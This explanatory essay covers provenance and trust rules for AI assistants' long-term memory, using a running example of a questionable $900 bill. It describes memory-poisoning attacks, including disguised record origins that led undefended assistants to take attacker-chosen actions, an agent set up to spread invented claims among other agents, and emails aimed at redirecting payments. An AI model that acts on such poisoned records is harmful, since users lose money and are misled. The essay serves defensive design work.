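Suppose Alice has agreed to Saturday and the restaurant has confirmed the table. It would be safe but tiresome for an assistant to keep saying "Your sister wrote that dinner has moved to Saturday." At some point it should be able to say "Dinner is on Saturday." But a false claim can also seem to gain support as the assistant summarizes it, other people react to it, and the sender repeats it.

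### Trust in a summary

The assistant's weekly summary states that Alice owes $900, and its only basis is the biller's email. Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *ClawMMU*, give the usual rule for such records: a summary "cannot be trusted more than its least trusted input". For a summary based on sources s₁ to sₙ, this means

trust(summary) = min(trust(s₁), …, trust(sₙ))

Suppose a system ranks Alice at 3, her sister at 2 and an unknown biller at 1. The weekly summary's sentence about the debt gets a 1, the lowest rank among its sources, and so does any monthly summary that repeats it. This rule goes back to a 1977 report on computer security by Kenneth Biba, and Veracium's assertion gate also uses it. In *MemLineage*'s version, a derived record counts as trusted only if every record it came from scores above a chosen threshold.

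ClawMMU also gives the language model the lowest trust level, because an email can influence what the model writes. Everything the model writes starts at that level, and only the user can raise it. Even an accurate note that Alice is vegetarian would stay there until she approved it. The assistant could still read the note, but couldn't use it to justify an action such as a payment. Nobody has built ClawMMU yet, and the design doesn't guarantee that a summary is correct.

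### One doubtful source in a long summary

A weekly summary usually covers more than one email. If it also mentions Alice's diet and the dinner, the minimum rule gives the whole summary the biller's rank, so the assistant would have to treat her vegetarianism as a stranger's claim. Security researchers call this spread of restrictions "label creep". Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) found in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that the size and layout of a system strongly affect how far restrictions spread, but that better design can't fully prevent the resulting loss of usefulness.

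One answer is to apply the rule to each claim separately. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, limit the authority of a claim to that of the least authoritative source supporting it, and ignore the other sources in the same summary. The difference looks like this for Alice:

| Statement in the summary | Sources | Rank if the summary has one rank | Rank if each claim has its own |
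|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is vegetarian | Alice | 1 | 3 |
| Dinner has moved to Saturday | Her sister | 1 | 2 |
| Alice owes $900 | The biller | 1 | 1 |
| Alice's bills this month total $1,340 | Alice and the biller | 1 | 1 |

The last row keeps the low rank because the total depends on the $900 as well as on bills that Alice entered herself.

This only works if the system knows which source supports which statement. When a model reads several sources together, developers can currently only assume that its output depends on all of them, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). Xu and colleagues similarly keep every possible source when a match is unclear, and use the lowest rank among them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a less restrictive method, in which software identifies the messages that influenced a response and has the model rewrite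 it from those alone. A memory system could also avoid much of the problem by consolidating each message separately, but it might then miss connections between them.

The minimum rule has another weakness, even for single claims. Suppose a restaurant's email also mentions that Alice is vegetarian, and the system adds it as a second source. Taken literally, the rule would now lower the claim to the restaurant's rank, although Alice's own statement was enough. The minimum makes sense for sources that a claim needs together, like the bills in a total. If either source would be enough alone, the system should use the better one:

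trust(claim) = the highest value, among the sets of sources that would be enough, of the lowest trust within the set

This matches He and Yu's rule that a claim survives the loss of one source if other valid evidence remains.

### Authority that depends on origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, applies inherited trust to assistants that can make payments, change settings or send data. The defence has four steps:

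1. When a record arrives, trusted software notes its origin from the channel it came through, never from its text.
2. Anything based on untrusted material stays untrusted, including the assistant's own summaries and the output of a trusted tool that processed the material.
3. Before a consequential action, the software checks where the important value came from, such as the account that will receive a payment.
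4. If that value came from an untrusted record, the action goes ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that specific action.

The words "verified by your bank" in the biller's email would make no difference, because the software doesn't use the email's text to determine the record's origin.

Louck used a model checker to test these rules on a small version of the system, with three memory slots, up to two sessions and a requirement of two confirming sources. The program checked all 3,270 states the system could reach and found none in which an untrusted record led to a consequential action without the required confirmation. A second check started from every state that met the safety condition, including ones the system couldn't normally reach, and confirmed that no single step would violate that condition. Louck argues that this extends the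 result to any number of records and sessions, but made that argument by hand.

The guarantee assumes that the software records every origin correctly, that the confirming sources are independent, and that nobody else controls the channel the user uses to approve actions. If a developer's mistake caused the software to record the biller's email as Alice's own message, the defence would let through the account number in that email.

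This defence also restricts what the assistant does but not what it says. The assistant couldn't pay the biller based on the email, but it could still tell Alice "You owe $900". Louck found that false memories still influenced answers under every defence tested, including this one.

In tests with eight models, attackers who disguised a record's origin got an undefended assistant to carry out their chosen action 68% of the time. With the defence, they never succeeded, and the assistant still carried out every legitimate action that had enough confirmation. The lack of successful attacks is not very surprising, because the rules forbid exactly the actions that the test counted. Removing the rule that lets independent sources raise a record's authority was more informative. Attacks still failed, but the share of useful tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

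### Which records count as separate evidence

He and Yu define independence by tracing each record back to its original sources, which they call roots. Two records a and b are independent if

Roots(a) ≠ ∅, Roots(b) ≠ ∅ and Roots(a) ∩ Roots(b) = ∅

In words, the system must be able to trace each record to at least one accepted source, and the two records must have no source in common. The table compares other records about Alice's debt with the biller's email.

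| Record | Original sources | Independent of the email? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's weekly summary | The biller's email | No |
| The accountant's opinion | The biller's email and Alice's chat message | No |
| An old note with no recorded source | None | No |
| A statement from the clinic's billing system | The clinic's records | Yes |

The accountant's opinion may be useful, since an accountant might spot a badly forged bill. But it can't count as a second report of the debt, because the accountant learned of the debt from the email.

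The system can reach this result only if it has a record of what the accountant had seen. If Alice had written only "My accountant says the bill is real", the system would trace the opinion to her chat message as an original source, find no overlap with the email, and wrongly treat the opinion and the email as independent. The assistant could avoid this by asking Alice what the accountant had looked at.

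The rule can also be too lenient about repeated messages. A system that treats each email as a separate source would count a biller's reminder as independent of the first email. Louck's stricter definition requires sources to have different identities, belong to separate organizations and share no underlying data. In one test, attackers controlled two trusted sources that shared a domain. A simple count of sources allowed the false action 67% of the time, while the stricter check never did. When attackers controlled two independent sources, both methods failed 67% of the time, and only requiring a third source stopped the attacks.

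In other cases He and Yu's rule is too strict. If the accountant had also checked the clinic's ledger, the opinion still wouldn't count, because it would share the email as a source. The system could fix this by storing the ledger check as a separate claim.

He and Yu's system never reclassifies unverified material as observed, even when strong new evidence supports it. Suppose the assistant guesses from the biller's email that Alice visited the clinic in May, and a clinic log later confirms the visit. The log becomes a new record, and if it turns out to describe another patient, the system can identify what remains as only a guess. As written, the rule checks only the records that a new item uses directly, so a designer would also need to stop a guess from becoming a recorded belief first and an observation later.

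### Repetition without new evidence

Counting the same source several times can make a weak claim look almost certain. Suppose the assistant starts with a 20% chance that Alice owes the money, and generously treats the biller as right 80% of the time. The formula in Singh's memory system multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 for each such report, so the email alone raises them from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%. If the assistant also counted the accountant's opinion and its own summary as separate, equally reliable reports, the odds would rise to 16:1, or 94%, with no new evidence about the debt.

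Language models tend to make a similar mistake. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models two tables that described the same fictional person, building or product but disagreed on one detail. Each table named a different source, and the model had to choose the correct detail. Most models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

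Showing the social media user's table twice was enough to reverse the preference for the government source. The researchers compared this with two ways of adding a second user who agreed with the first:

| How the prompt presented the social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30 percentage points |
| Two identical tables from different users | 34 percentage points |
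| One table credited to both users | 6 percentage points |

Repeating one person's claim influenced the models nearly as much as adding a copy credited to someone else. When both names appeared above a single table, the models still preferred the government source. This supports merging the weekly summary with the biller's email before the model reads them, because the note "repeated in the assistant's weekly summary" should influence the model less than a second line stating the debt.

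Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and added an instruction to consider credibility. In conflicts between a government source and an unattributed claim, this cut the effect of repetition by 79%, from 45.9 points to about 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training used newspapers and individuals, so the improvement carried over to kinds of sources the model hadn't been trained on. But the test used neat tables and didn't let models reason before answering, so it may not predict how a current assistant would handle a real inbox.

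Models can also learn to use the links between reports. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models on sets of reports, with each report marked as a new observation or a repeat of an old one. A repeat should leave the model's estimate unchanged, and a new observation should change it by the amount probability theory determines.

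After ordinary training on the correct probabilities, eight repetitions of one observation shifted the models' log-odds by an average of about 1.0 to 1.1, enough to move an estimate from 50% to about 73% or 75%. Training that explicitly penalized such shifts reduced them by 89 to 91%. It also reduced errors in responding to new evidence by 41 to 44%, so the models were still using new information. The researchers gave the models correct links throughout, which a memory store couldn't do if its sources were missing or wrong.

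### A false claim that outlasts its source

Repetition is harder to detect when several AI agents share information, because each may restate a claim in its own words. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put six agents in a simulated network. One had instructions to promote an invented claim, and the other five judged it for themselves. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a shared collection of web pages. Any agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which the others could find.

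The researchers tested ten models on 540 false claims. When asked about the claims directly, each model accepted between 0 and 9% of them. After ten rounds of interaction, the agents accepted between 34 and 96%, depending on the model and how the agents were connected. Average rates were 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. The claims were about invented things, so agents couldn't find reliable pages that contradicted them. This makes some acceptance understandable, but the four Qwen models also accepted 82% of the claims designed to be impossible.

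Removing the agent that had started the claim made almost no difference. In tests with two small models, acceptance five rounds later was within 0.8 percentage points of its earlier level, because the articles and memories were still there. The researchers then compared several remedies on Qwen3-8B:

| Remedy | Final acceptance |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Labelling the original web pages as official | 83.4% |
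| Reminding agents to judge the evidence independently | 79.7% |
| Publishing articles that refute the claim | 57.1% |
| Sending a correction to every agent | 27.8% |

General warnings did little to reduce the false belief, and specific corrections did much more, but neither eliminated it. Similarly, a biller's apology might only partly correct Alice's assistant if the weekly summary stayed in memory as a separate fact. The study didn't test whether tracing the articles back to their common source would help. Under He and Yu's rule, the articles would add no independent support if the system had recorded that they were all based on the first agent's claim.

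### Checking a second source

A record that can settle the question may be more useful than several people's reports. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon gave the access-control agent a company directory as well as its memory. The memory still described Alice as an admin, but the directory correctly listed her as a viewer. Kwon tried 30 requests on each of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1.

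All three decided every request correctly, with no wrong grants and no escalations. They also granted legitimate requests when the memory and directory agreed. With the directory, they decided correctly even when the prompt presented the false memory as fact and included no warning. The improvement therefore came from the directory, not from the instruction to distrust memory, which on its own had led agents to escalate everything.

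The experiment assumed that the directory was always right. An agent that ignored its memory and followed the directory would have scored just as well, so the result doesn't show that models can weigh two fallible sources against each other. Kwon acknowledges that a second source could be out of date or contain planted information. The same models had accepted a record falsely credited to the "system of record", so a developer needs to fetch the directory entry through a channel that outsiders can't write to.

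For Alice, the equivalent would be the clinic's patient portal, if the bill is in the name of a clinic she uses. The assistant should open the portal from an address Alice already has, because a link in the biller's email might lead to a page the biller controls, which would only repeat the claim. Her bank can confirm what she has paid, but not what she owes.

If the portal shows no balance, the assistant could say "Your clinic's portal shows no unpaid bill." That is safer than "You don't owe anything", because a laboratory or another clinic might have sent a genuine bill. If the portal shows that Alice owes $900 and the assistant's policy is to accept the clinic's records, the assistant could reasonably state the debt as fact, although the clinic may have made a mistake. The assistant should still be able to name the portal if Alice asks how it knows.

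### What the user's confirmation can settle

The assistant could also ask Alice to confirm a claim, but what her answer settles depends on what it is about.

| Alice's answer | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, keep meat off the menu" | Her preference for this dinner | What she will want next year |
| "Yes, book the table for Saturday" | Her decision to book | Whether her family will come |
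| "Yes, pay the $900" | Her permission for the payment | Whether she owes the money |
| "Yes, I owe it" | That she accepts the bill | Whether the bill is valid |

The last answer can still be good evidence. It counts for much more if Alice remembers the treatment and agreed to the price beforehand than if she has only read the email. The assistant can find out what her answer is based on by asking "Do you recognize this bill?" or "Did you check it with the clinic?" If it asks "Is this correct?", she may just repeat what she has read.

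The systems described above treat confirmation mainly as permission to act. In Xu and colleagues' design, the assistant needs confirmation to make purchases but not to look things up. The software must record an event in the user interface, such as Alice pressing a button, so a memory containing the words "user-confirmed" has no effect. The confirmation must match the action and its target, and may include an expiry date or a maximum amount. In Louck's version, a confirmation works once and becomes invalid if the payee or amount changes.

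Hu and colleagues also consider permission that a user gives in advance, for example to pay the rent every month. Such permission applies only if the model read no untrusted content before proposing the payment. Otherwise, the user has to approve the exact payment. Without this condition, a malicious email might lead the model to send Alice's rent to a different account under her general permission.

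These protections depend on Alice understanding what she approves. One of the guarantees in *PerMIT* (2026), another design for protecting an assistant's memory, assumes that a user who accepts something intends exactly that. Xu and colleagues exclude cases in which someone tricks the user into giving a real confirmation. A convincing biller could trick Alice this way, and the payment would then be authorized even though the debt was false.

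The assistant should therefore store what Alice did, such as "Alice approved a payment of $900 to this biller on 3 June." If it stored "Alice confirmed that she owes this biller $900", a later demand would seem to fit an established debt. The minimum rule wouldn't catch the mistake, because the record would have Alice as its source.

Some third parties can settle a claim themselves. If Alice's sister is organizing the dinner, the date is largely her decision. Confirmation from a relative who heard the date from her would add little. It is more useful for Alice to call her sister and check that she sent the message. If she did, the assistant can put the dinner in the calendar for Saturday and stop attributing the date to her, at least until she changes it again. Proving that the biller sent the email wouldn't establish the debt, because a biller can't create a debt by asking for money.
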